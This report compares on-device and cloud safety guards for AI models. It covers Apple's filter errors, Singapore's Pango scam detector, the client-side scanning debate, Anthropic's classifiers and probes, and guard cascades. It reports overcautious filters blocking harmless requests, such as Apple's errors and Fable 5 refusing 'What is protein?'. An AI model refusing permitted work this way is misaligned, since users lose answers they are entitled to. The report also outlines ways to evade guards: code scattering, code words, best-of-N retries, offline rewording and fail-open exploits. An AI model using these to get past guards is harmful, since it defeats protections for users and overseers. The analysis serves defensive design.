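In July 2025 such a filter proved too strict in a test version of Apple's software. In the Apple forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, developers complained that code that had worked in the previous version now produced safety errors. One reported that a simple chat app failed on about half of all prompts, and that the same prompt could succeed or fail at random. Another said that errors had risen from roughly 10 percent of requests to all of them after the update. Apple's own sample app for planning trips could not produce an itinerary.

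The blocked texts included a sentence about the television comedy *Murderbot* and a blogger's recommendation of a folding phone stand. Several developers were working with health data, and one of them found that harmless prompts failed once they were longer than about 4,000 characters, which suggests some of the errors had little to do with content.

An Apple engineer, Ziqiao Chen, explained that the error meant the system had judged a prompt to be possibly sensitive or unsafe. Chen advised developers to remove words that might be sensitive, add detail to short prompts, and send Apple a report if the text was harmless. Developers can reword their own instructions, but this doesn't help an app that summarises news or email, because the app cannot change what other people have written.

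Apple's developer documentation describes a looser setting, "permissive content transformations", for apps that transform existing text, for example by summarising an article or labelling the topic of a chat that contains swearing. When the app requests ordinary text, this setting skips the filters and the app no longer receives their errors. The model can still generate a refusal because of its refusal training. If the app requests data in a fixed structure, the standard filters still apply.

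The setting makes sense, since a summary of an unpleasant article does little harm beyond that of the article itself. But the setting leaves refusal training as the only protection Apple supplies in the apps that read the most text from strangers.

The complaints do not give a normal error rate, because the software was unfinished and people with working apps had no reason to post in the thread. But they show a drawback of private checking. A cloud provider would see a sudden jump in blocked requests on its own servers, while Apple's engineer had to ask developers what they had done to trigger the error, and the company depended on them to send examples.

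### Singapore's scam detector

Singapore has lost more than 4 billion Singapore dollars to scams since 2019. On 14 October 2026, its Government Technology Agency (GovTech) and Google DeepMind announced a model that looks for scams in private chats. DeepMind's announcement, *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026), says the system uses lightweight models from Google's Gemma family and sends no data to the cloud. GovTech released it three weeks later as a test version of an Android app, AntiScam Pango, according to *New GovTech-Google DeepMind app flags potential scams by analysing incoming messages* (The Straits Times, 2026).

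Chat scams are hard to check for in the cloud. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones of the people in the conversation can decrypt them. Jasmin Lau, the minister who launched the scam-warning app Pango, said in Lianhe Zaobao's *用AI分析手机聊天示警诈骗 政府科技局推新应用Pango* (2026) that this protects privacy but also prevents outsiders from noticing a scam and warning the victim. A cloud guard would need a copy of each message after the phone had decrypted it, which would undo much of that privacy protection. Many people would refuse to allow this with a government agency involved. A guard on the phone can check the decrypted message without sending a copy elsewhere.

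Pango uses an Android permission that lets an app see notifications as they arrive. It reads the preview text of new messages from WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS without opening the messaging apps. According to Pango's help page, the app cannot scroll through old chats or see anything sent or received before the user installed it. Apple does not give iPhone apps this access to notifications, so there is no iPhone version yet.

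Clubic's *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs* describes a two-stage check announced in October. A light, low-power program scans each incoming message for suspicious signs. If it finds any, a specialised Gemma model examines a larger set of messages. Pango links successive messages from the same sender, because a fake recruiter may chat harmlessly for days before asking for a fee. If the conversation looks like a scam, the phone shows a warning that explains which signs it found. The app does not block or delete anything, and the user decides what to do.

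GovTech and DeepMind trained the model on anonymised scam reports and intelligence about current scams, and tested it on invented conversations that imitated local speech, according to The Straits Times' *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users*. They needed no private chats, but scam reports contain mostly scams and few examples of how friends and relatives ordinarily write, which could lead to false alarms.

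Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* lists two kinds of data that can leave the phone. Users who report a message first see what the report contains, then send the message's text and the sender's number or account name for review. Users can also turn on analytics, which send GovTech a summary of the scam patterns the app has detected, but no message text. Scanning needs no internet connection. Another help page, Pango's *Can anyone else see my private messages?*, states that only reports leave the phone. This is wrong for anyone who has turned on analytics, and the page should be corrected because the app depends on trust.

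Google had published no detailed figures on accuracy or false alarms when it announced the project. Post Today's *สิงค์โปร์จับมือ Google พัฒนาโมเดล AI ตรวจจับสแกมเมอร์ผ่านข้อความ* (2026), a Thai news report, gives an accuracy of 89 percent but names no source and describes no test. It also dates the app's release to 14 October, the day of the announcement, so the figure deserves little weight. Even if the figure is right, its meaning depends on what it measures. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 conversations are scams and the model judges 89 percent of both scams and harmless chats correctly. It would catch about nine scams and raise about 109 false alarms. If 89 percent is instead the share of warnings that are correct, the app would be very useful.

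Pango can miss messages however good its model is, because of how it gets their text. Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?* warns that the app may not scan messages in muted chats, or messages that arrive while the user is reading the conversation. Someone exchanging quick messages with a scammer has the chat open, so the app may scan the fewest messages when the victim is about to pay.

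Keeping everything on the phone also makes it harder to warn others. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, praised the project for leaving messages on people's devices. In the same speech, reported in CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices*, she said that a victim may meet a scammer on social media, move to a messaging app and then pay through a bank, and that no single defender sees the whole chain. She wanted a signal detected in one place to trigger action elsewhere. Pango can supply such a signal only if the user sends a report or has switched on analytics.

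Google is willing to check private messages in the cloud. Its Messages app already had a scam detector that ran on the phone, which Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* presented as a way to give real-time warnings while protecting privacy. In October 2026 Google announced an optional setting that sends conversations with unknown senders to larger Gemini models in the cloud, as Help Net Security's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026) reports. Google says the messages are encrypted and processed in a sealed system that its own staff cannot see into. The on-device model still checks links, but only on recent high-end phones such as the Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26, according to Engadget's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*. The privacy argument for checking on the device is therefore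 weaker when the alternative is a sealed cloud system that users trust than when it is an ordinary cloud service.

### Could the guard become a spy?

Software that reads every private message to protect the user could also report on the user. Security researchers have argued for years about this risk in "client-side scanning", which means inspecting content on a person's device before encryption or after decryption.

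In August 2021, Apple set off the largest dispute by announcing that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the images and could report the account. Apple argued that this was more private than searching everyone's photos on its servers, because it would learn nothing about accounts below the threshold.

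Fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Ronald Rivest, objected in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that such a system searches the devices of people who are not suspected of anything, and that a government could extend it to political material by changing the list of fingerprints. Users would have no good way to find out. Apple said it would refuse such demands and use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. It dropped the plan in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a campaign group, it adopted much of its critics' argument, warning that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

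Some experts still defend the technique. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, wrote in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that they had found no reason it could not be made safe in many situations. They proposed that several independent bodies vouch for the list of fingerprints so that no single government could alter it.

Language models make it harder to inspect what a device checks for. When Google demonstrated its scam detector for calls in 2024, Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messenger Signal, called it dangerous. She warned that a phone able to recognise talk typical of scams could as easily recognise talk typical of someone seeking an abortion or planning to expose an employer. Unlike a fingerprint, which matches a particular picture, a model recognises kinds of conversation, and it is hard to tell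 from its billions of weights which kinds.

The best reply is that Pango and Google's call detector give their verdicts to the user, while Apple's 2021 system would have sent its verdict to Apple and possibly on to the authorities, whether or not the user agreed. Users choose to turn Pango on, and they can turn it off or ignore its warnings. An ordinary cloud guard protects less against misuse, because its operator already has the text and could search it for something else without changing anything on the phone.

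This reply holds only if the software stays the same. Pango already has permission to read notifications and a way to send reports, so an update could make it report some conversations automatically with few other changes. A user can put the phone in flight mode to confirm that scanning works offline, and a researcher can record what the app transmits. Those tests cover only the version tested, so they would have to be repeated after every update.

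## The case for checking in the cloud

A provider that runs the guard on its own servers can see the guard's mistakes directly, which Apple could not do. Once the provider corrects the guard, every user gets the new version with their next message. The provider can also run a larger guard than any phone could hold. Users can send text to this guard but cannot switch it off, copy it or examine its internals. And because the provider handles everyone's requests, it can notice an attack spread over many messages or accounts.

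Large providers combine several checks. Classifiers screen the prompt and the answer during the conversation. Providers also limit how much an account can send, and they can suspend an account that keeps trying to get past the classifiers. They store conversations for a while so that software can search them for patterns and people can review flagged cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detail about its classifiers and how much computing power they use.

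### Screening both sides of a conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original design, which used two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may help with, and generated training examples from it. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

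The classifiers were meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But they added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, and Claude refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this design. An attacker can scatter the words of a harmful question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble them, so that the input classifier detects only harmless fragments. Or the attacker can tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. The answer then looks like a recipe to the output classifier, which doesn't receive the prompt that explains the code words. These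 tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This made code words easier to spot but took 50 percent more computing. To reduce that, the company put a classifier a third of the size in front of it. The small classifier reads everything and passes about 10 percent of the traffic to the large one. It can be set to flag too much, because a false alarm only leads to a check by the large classifier, which the user doesn't notice. Together with newer, more efficient models, this cut the computing needed to less than a fifth.

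### Reading the model's own activity

The cheapest check does not read the text at all. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which engineers call activations. A probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations and *w* a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a number between 0 and 1.

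Anthropic averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token would not set off an alarm. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. The training therefore gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, and does not penalise the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score.

For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, such a probe performs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion weights performs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In Anthropic's final system, a probe monitors all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier, and the two scores are then combined. The table gives Cunningham and colleagues' results for each design. They count an attack as a serious breach if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions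 about weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing for the checks | Serious breaches found by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 percent | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 percent |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 percent | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038 percent |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 percent | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036 percent |
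| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 percent | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050 percent |

The original checks added 23.7 percent to the model's computing. The newer checks need only 3.5 percent as much computing as the original ones, so they add about 0.8 percent, which agrees with Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1 percent. A provider that would have needed 2,370 extra accelerators for every 10,000 now needs about 100.

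The improvement in security is less certain. At the original design's rate, testers would have found three or four serious breaches in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. In the final system, no tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. But experts outside the paid testing programme found some in the version with a small and a large classifier.

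The refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude traffic, while the system ran in the background without blocking anything. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any harmful ones. The rate is very low, but a billion devices with 50 exchanges a day each would still produce 25 million refusals daily.

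Google uses probes in its public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the guard. The probe studied most closely in the paper wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 percent. Both missed 8.6 percent of plainly worded attacks. When an attack developed over several messages, the probe missed 26 percent and Gemini 14 percent. When the attacker hid the request in a story, the probe missed 42 percent and Gemini 21 percent.

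A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99 percent of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. Using the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens instead cut the miss rate to 3 percent.

Kramár and colleagues at Google also tried consulting Gemini only when the probe was unsure. This gave a lower overall error than using Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. This error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, so it favours a guard that rarely interrupts people. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

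A probe needs little computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed, so it has to run where the model runs. If a phone ran the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model and sent its activations to a probe in the cloud, every token would produce 86 KB of data (28 layers of 1,536 numbers at 2 bytes each). An exchange of 2,000 tokens would produce 172 MB, compared with 8 KB for the text, and take 15 minutes to upload at 1.5 megabits per second. Uploading the activations from a single layer would still take half a minute. The cloud could recreate the activations by running its own copy of the phone's model on the text, but that takes as much computation as running a separate guard of the same size.

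One objection to cloud checking is that the provider pays for every check. The expense hardly matters at 1 percent extra, but it is that low only when the main model also runs in the cloud. To check a model that runs on phones, the provider would have to pay for a full guard, and the estimate of thousands of accelerators is for this case. The phone could run a probe on its own model with almost no extra computation, but then the guard would again be on a device the user controls.

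### How quickly a provider can change its guard

In June 2026 Anthropic had to change its safeguards quickly. It had just released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills, behind unusually strict classifiers when researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model point out weaknesses in software. On 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users because the company could not reliably check anyone's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The model returned on 1 July.

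Withdrawing the model took hours, but developing and testing the new classifier took about two weeks, longer than the hours supporters of cloud checking often promise for a correction. Once the classifier was ready, Anthropic could apply it to everyone without waiting for people to install an update. Because it was made in haste, it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Fable 5's classifiers were already blocking a lot of harmless requests, because Anthropic had deliberately set them to block some probably innocent questions as a safety margin. When a classifier flags a question, the system usually passes it to a less capable Claude model, so the user still gets an answer. A phone with only one model can't do this. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports the company's claim that questions would be passed to the other model in less than 5 percent of sessions.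 "What is protein?" was one of those questions, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though Fable 5 was answering it normally within days.

Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice and retraining the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The 0.05 percent refusal rate on Claude's earlier traffic therefore can't be used to predict how often a cloud guard will interfere with legitimate questions, because that depends on how dangerous the provider thinks the model is and how wide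 a safety margin it chooses.

The June withdrawal also illustrates the drawback of central control, since a single decision or failure can affect every user at once. If a data centre that runs both the model and the guard goes down, users get no answers at all, so nothing gets through unchecked. If only the guard is in the cloud and it goes down, the phone has to either answer without a check or refuse to answer, as it does when it loses its signal.

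### Patterns across messages and accounts

Some attacks are hard to recognise from one message. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt and hopes that one works. If each has probability *p* of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a guard lets through 1 percent of attempts, an attacker who can make 300 has a 95 percent chance of success. If the provider suspends the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 18 percent. An attacker with a copy of the model and its guard on a phone can make all 300 attempts offline without anyone knowing.

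A suspended attacker can open another account or steal someone else's, so the provider has to connect activity across accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that criminals have used login details stolen from companies, and that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Comparing accounts could also help against prompt injection. A guard that checks mail for millions of people could detect the same hidden instruction arriving in thousands of mailboxes, much as spam filters do, whereas a single phone receives only one of those emails.

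To find such patterns, the provider has to keep what people write. When other companies use OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI by default stores the prompts, answers and classifier results for up to 30 days. Anthropic already kept ordinary users' conversations. In June 2026 it also began to require business customers who previously had zero-retention agreements to accept 30 days' storage if they wanted to use its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and possibly bad for business, but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

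One objection to checking in the cloud is that the provider can read private text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says its staff cannot do so by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after software has flagged it, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations that test AI models still refused to send Fable 5 their confidential test questions because Anthropic would store them.

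Both companies have since looked for ways to find patterns without holding the text themselves. Anthropic plans to have business customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software would search the records and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff would investigate. This should work well if a thief has stolen a bank's login details, but less well if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic says that until the system is ready, eligible companies can use even the newer Fable 5.2 with nothing stored. Their traffic therefore goes without monitoring that Anthropic had called essential.

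OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced a version in August that also sends the company the type and severity of any misuse the software finds. OpenAI can act on that warning without seeing the text, and a customer who disagrees can share the conversation in an appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which the company keeps for human review.

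Neither arrangement helps someone using an assistant on a phone much. Axios notes that OpenAI designed its system for businesses and developers, not ChatGPT subscribers, and Anthropic's consumer plans store conversations as before. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes a more general reply to the privacy objection, which is that sealed cloud hardware could check text without giving staff routine access to it.

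### What stays behind when a model is downloaded

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train the refusals out of the models, and that OpenAI could neither add protections afterwards nor withdraw access. In some cases, developers will have to build their own replacements for the protections around OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build and run the systems around the models.

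Downloaded models come with some protection. OpenAI removed dangerous biological material from the training data for its downloadable models, trained them to refuse harmful requests, and taught them to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, and a user's over text returned by other software. The download does not include the provider's classifiers, stored conversations or power to suspend accounts, which remain on its servers.

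Since OpenAI could not rely on those checks, it tested what would happen without them by training a private copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Its safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for "High" capability in either field. OpenAI's case for releasing the weights therefore rests partly on the model being too weak to give an attacker that level of help, even if someone removes its refusals.

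The same reasoning weakens the case for sending everything a phone's model writes to the cloud. Even the smaller gpt-oss model needs about 16 GB of memory, more than most phones have, and the models that fit are much smaller. Anthropic built its strictest classifiers for a model that can outperform experts at some biological tasks and has to run in a data centre anyway. A phone's model can still write a threatening letter or obey an instruction hidden in an email, but preventing those harms does not obviously require such a large classifier.

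## The case for dividing the check between device and cloud

A phone could run a small guard and send only the requests it cannot settle to a larger guard in the cloud. Anthropic and Google already combine a check that needs little computing power with one that needs more inside their data centres, and OpenAI does the same to prevent biological misuse of its GPT-5 reasoning models. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect biological topics, then a reasoning model to determine whether the user may see the answer.

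Dividing the check between device and cloud means moving the check that needs less computing power onto the phone. Most text would then stay on the phone, and the provider would need far fewer servers than if it checked everything itself.

### How a cascade works

Engineers call such a sequence of checks a cascade. On a phone, the local guard reads the request and estimates the probability that it is harmful, as a score between 0 and 1. The phone passes the request if the score is below a lower threshold and blocks it if the score is above an upper one. If the score falls between the two, the phone escalates the request by sending the text to the cloud guard, and follows the cloud guard's verdict. The model's answer and any action it proposes can go through the same steps.

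The wider the gap between the thresholds, the more requests the cloud guard has to check. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, about 8 percent of traffic falls into the gap. The small classifier that Cunningham and colleagues put in front of Anthropic's larger one has no upper threshold, so it can pass or escalate a request but cannot refuse one. If a phone used this design, it could not block any requests while offline.

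The average cost of checking a request is

cost = local cost + share escalated × cloud cost

Checking everything from a billion devices with a cloud guard of 8 billion weights would take about 46,000 accelerators, by the earlier estimate. If the devices sent only 5 percent of requests to the cloud, the provider would need about 2,300 accelerators and would receive 20 terabytes of text a day instead of 400.

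The same formula gives the average wait, with times in place of costs. Every request has to wait for the local guard, and an escalated one then has to wait for the cloud as well. A cascade is therefore faster on average than sending everything to the cloud only if

local time < (1 − share escalated) × cloud time

where the cloud time includes the network. Since a phone reads long texts much more slowly than the cloud can check them, a cascade saves servers and protects privacy there but makes people wait longer. It can be faster for short chat messages.

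### Ten thousand requests

Suppose people make 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The local guard blocks 70 of the harmful requests, passes 10 and escalates 20 to the cloud guard. It also escalates 495 of the 9,900 harmless requests and passes the rest. The cloud guard catches 90 percent of the harmful requests it receives. For simplicity, assume that neither guard blocks any harmless requests.

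The phones send 515 requests to the cloud. The cloud guard blocks 18 of the 20 harmful ones and misses 2. Together with the 10 that the phones passed, 12 harmful requests get through. In general,

share of harm missed = share passed locally + share escalated × (1 − cloud catch rate)

which here is 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 12 percent.

If the phones had sent everything to the same cloud guard, 10 harmful requests would have got through. The cascade does nearly as well with about a twentieth of the traffic, which is the main argument for it. The comparison slightly overstates the cascade's performance, because requests that are hard for a small guard to classify are probably harder than average for a large one too.

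Even a perfect cloud guard would leave 10 harmful requests undetected, because they never reach it. The provider would not know about them, but could estimate their number by having phones escalate a random 5 percent of the requests they pass. That would add 471 requests to the 515. On average, the added requests would include half of one missed harmful request, which is enough for a good estimate across millions of users. However, people's private text would leave their phones even when nothing about it looked suspicious.

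The phone's owner can also exploit this weakness by rewording a request offline until the local guard passes it with a confident score.

### Failing open or closed

When the phone has no connection, it has to decide what to do with the 515 requests it would have escalated.

| Situation | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Requests sent to the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 12 | 0 | 515 |
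| Offline, failing open | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Offline, failing closed | 10 | 495 | 0 |
| Connected, cloud guard checks everything | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |

If the system fails open, anyone with a harmful request can raise their chance of success from 12 to 30 percent by turning on flight mode. If it fails closed, flight mode no longer helps them, but the phone will refuse one in 20 harmless requests from someone who has lost signal, such as a passenger on a train through the mountains.

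Prompt injection differs because the sender of a malicious email usually cannot cut the victim's connection, and the victim has no reason to. The most damaging actions, such as forwarding messages or sending money, also need a connection. A phone can hold such an action until it is back online and the cloud guard has checked it. Failing closed therefore disrupts these actions little, but it is much more disruptive for work that people expect to do offline, such as summarising a saved document.

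### Choosing what to escalate

In the example, the local guard was uncertain about 20 of the 30 harmful requests it failed to block. A cascade works well only if the small guard is uncertain about most of the cases it gets wrong. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two of Meta's guard models, which have 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

The researchers first calculated how well a perfect selector would do, one that used the large guard only where the large guard was right and the small one wrong. It would need the large guard for 5.09 percent of a standard set of test cases. The combined system would reach an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the small guard and 0.71 for the large one. (F1 combines missed harm and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.) The combined system would beat the large guard because the small one is sometimes right where the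 large one is wrong.

A real selector doesn't have the correct answers. A common method is to escalate a case to the large guard whenever the small guard's score is uncertain, which in this study meant between about 0.11 and 0.89. Across six sets of test cases, this method picked the right cases with an average F1 of only 0.35. Three standard techniques for making the small guard's scores match its real error rate made the selection worse. Lee and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate score from the small guard gives no information about which cases the large guard would get right.

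Their alternative is a small network trained to recognise, from the small guard's internal activations, when the large guard would help. It raised the average F1 to 0.50, although it did worse than the simple method on one of the six sets. A phone could run this network with little extra computation, since the guard has already computed the activations, but it would still miss many of the cases the cloud could have corrected.

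*CT0* (2026) gives an idea of how many harmful requests get through as a result. A small classifier checked 2,210 requests in 8 milliseconds each and sent about a third of them, those with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, to a larger model. Together, the two missed about 112 of the 2,000 harmful requests. When the larger model checked every request itself, it missed 69, with almost the same number of false alarms. The small classifier must therefore have passed at least 40 or so harmful requests that the larger model would have caught. Nearly all the requests in this test were attacks, so the share sent to the larger model would be different for ordinary users.

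*RADE* (2026) proposes that the choice should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Put as a formula, escalation is worthwhile when

probability of harm × cloud catch rate × damage > cost of escalating

If a wrong payment does a hundred times as much damage as an offensive summary, the phone should escalate payments at a score one hundredth as high. *RADE* also recommends allowing escalation after the model has answered, because a request can look simple until a search fails or the sources contradict each other.

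### COGNIT-Guard and SWARM-LLM

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) measured a complete cascade, though one for servers. An ordinary Intel processor runs a simple classifier based largely on word frequencies. If the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold, the request goes to a language model with 322 million weights, which runs on a Huawei data-centre chip and gives a verdict without writing any text.

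Chen designed the system for Chinese questions about law and regulations, where guards tend to block questions that mention a crime. Of 238 harmless questions, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign websites breaks a particular law, the language model wrongly blocked 85 before special training and one afterward.

In a live test of 130 requests, the classifier on the Intel processor decided 123 itself and escalated 7 to the larger model, which judged all 7 correctly. The system's only mistake was a harmful request that the classifier was confident enough to pass without escalating.

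The average check took 41.63 milliseconds, as the formula for waiting time predicts. The classifier took 38.91 milliseconds for every request, and the 5.4 percent that it escalated to the larger model took another 50.57, including 28.80 for the handover. The larger model's own work took only 21.77 milliseconds, less than the classifier's. If every request had gone straight to the larger model with the same handover, the average would have been only about 9 milliseconds longer.

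A test on 635 stored requests suggests that the cascade has to escalate a large share of requests to be useful. The classifier alone judged 617 correctly. Escalating 8 percent of requests to the larger model raised this to 618, escalating a third raised it to 626, and escalating all of them raised it to 628. Most of the mistakes that the larger model could correct were evidently not among the classifier's least confident verdicts.

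The system also did poorly outside its speciality. On 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, the larger model was right 65 percent of the time, even after Chen had added general examples to its training. Answering "safe" every time would have scored 67 percent. COGNIT-Guard shows that the calculations behind a cascade hold on real hardware, but its accuracy on legal questions is a poor guide to how well a phone's guard would handle everything people type.

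*SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026) comes closer to a phone's situation, because it connects small local models to a large one over the internet. A local gateway first estimates how risky a request is. If the risk is above 0.7, the gateway sends the request to a cloud model with 70 billion weights. Otherwise it measures how uncertain a small model is about its answer. It accepts the answer if the uncertainty is low, asks other small models if it is moderate, and sends the request to the cloud model if it is high. When the cloud is unavailable, risky requests get a refusal or a safe local reply, and other requests get the best local answer.

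Dahshan and colleagues did not test whether these rules make the system safer. Their 50 test prompts included 10 about safety, and the gateway sent 8 of those to the cloud. They did not score the answers to these 10 prompts, so the results do not show whether the cloud model refused what it should have, or how the local models responded to the other two.

The risk estimate is meant to cover leaks of personal data as well as harmful content, but under the rules a high estimate sends the prompt to the cloud. A prompt flagged because it contains someone's medical details would therefore leave the building. Trying local models first also took longer, averaging 5.08 seconds per answer, compared with 4.47 seconds when every prompt went to the cloud.

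### What the cloud guard has to receive

Two checks that each work well can still fail together if one does not pass the other the information it needs. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built several checks around a model with 4 billion weights, then removed the links between the checks but kept the checks.

In one experiment, a model answered questions using passages the system had looked up, and a final check tested whether the passages supported each answer. When the researchers withheld the passages from this check, its accuracy over 200 cases fell from 96.0 to 69.5 percent. Most of the new errors were good answers it blocked, and the share of answers blocked rose from 5.5 to 34.0 percent.

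The whole system ran in one place, so this did not test dividing checks between a device and the cloud. But a phone would create the same gap if it sent the cloud guard a summary of an email without the email itself. Anthropic's original output classifier had a similar gap. It missed code words because it never received the prompt.

Sending more context to the cloud means sending more private text. *CoSense-LLM* (2025), a system that interprets sensor data, removes personal details before any escalation and lets only codes and cleaned-up metadata leave the device. In an email assistant, this approach could remove the evidence a guard needs. A guard can detect that a reply is going to a stranger only if it can compare the address with the original sender's. Replacing the addresses with labels such as "address A" and "address B" would hide them but still allow the comparison. Other evidence,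 such as the wording of a hidden instruction, is harder to disguise without losing it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a system that continues even when a check records a rejection. The share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5 to 54.0 percent. A phone that shows an answer or takes an action before the cloud guard responds has the same problem, so it needs to wait for the guard's decision at least when a mistake would be hard to undo.

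### Servers that the provider cannot look into

An ordinary cloud guard gives the provider readable copies of the escalated requests, which probably include some of the most sensitive things people write. Apple and Google have built sealed servers, whose special hardware hides the data they process even from the company's own administrators. Both companies use these servers to run AI models for phones, and a cloud guard could run on them too.

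Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how an iPhone checks a server before sending it anything. The server's security hardware makes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that nobody can copy out of the hardware. Apple lists the fingerprints of its releases in a public log and cannot remove an entry unnoticed. The iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers whose signed fingerprint matches the log can read it, and not the machines that relay it. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can search it for ways it could leak data.

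Each server deletes the request after returning the answer. Administrators cannot log in remotely, and the server has no general-purpose logging, so only a fixed set of measurements can leave it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential proves, without identifying the phone, that it may use the service. An attacker who took over one server therefore could not steer a particular person's requests to it.

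Apple has used servers in Google's data centres since June 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company would phase in the protections for these servers over a summer test period and keep full control of the software.

Google's phones use a similar system, but it requires more trust in Google. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), an internal Google service checks each server's software and gives a secret key to the servers that pass. The phone sends data only to servers that hold such a key. Google publishes fingerprints of the software, but at launch it had not yet given outside experts a way to inspect the evidence behind the checks. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes an outside review of the design and selected components, and the full report by NCC Group (2025) acknowledges limited coverage of a few components.

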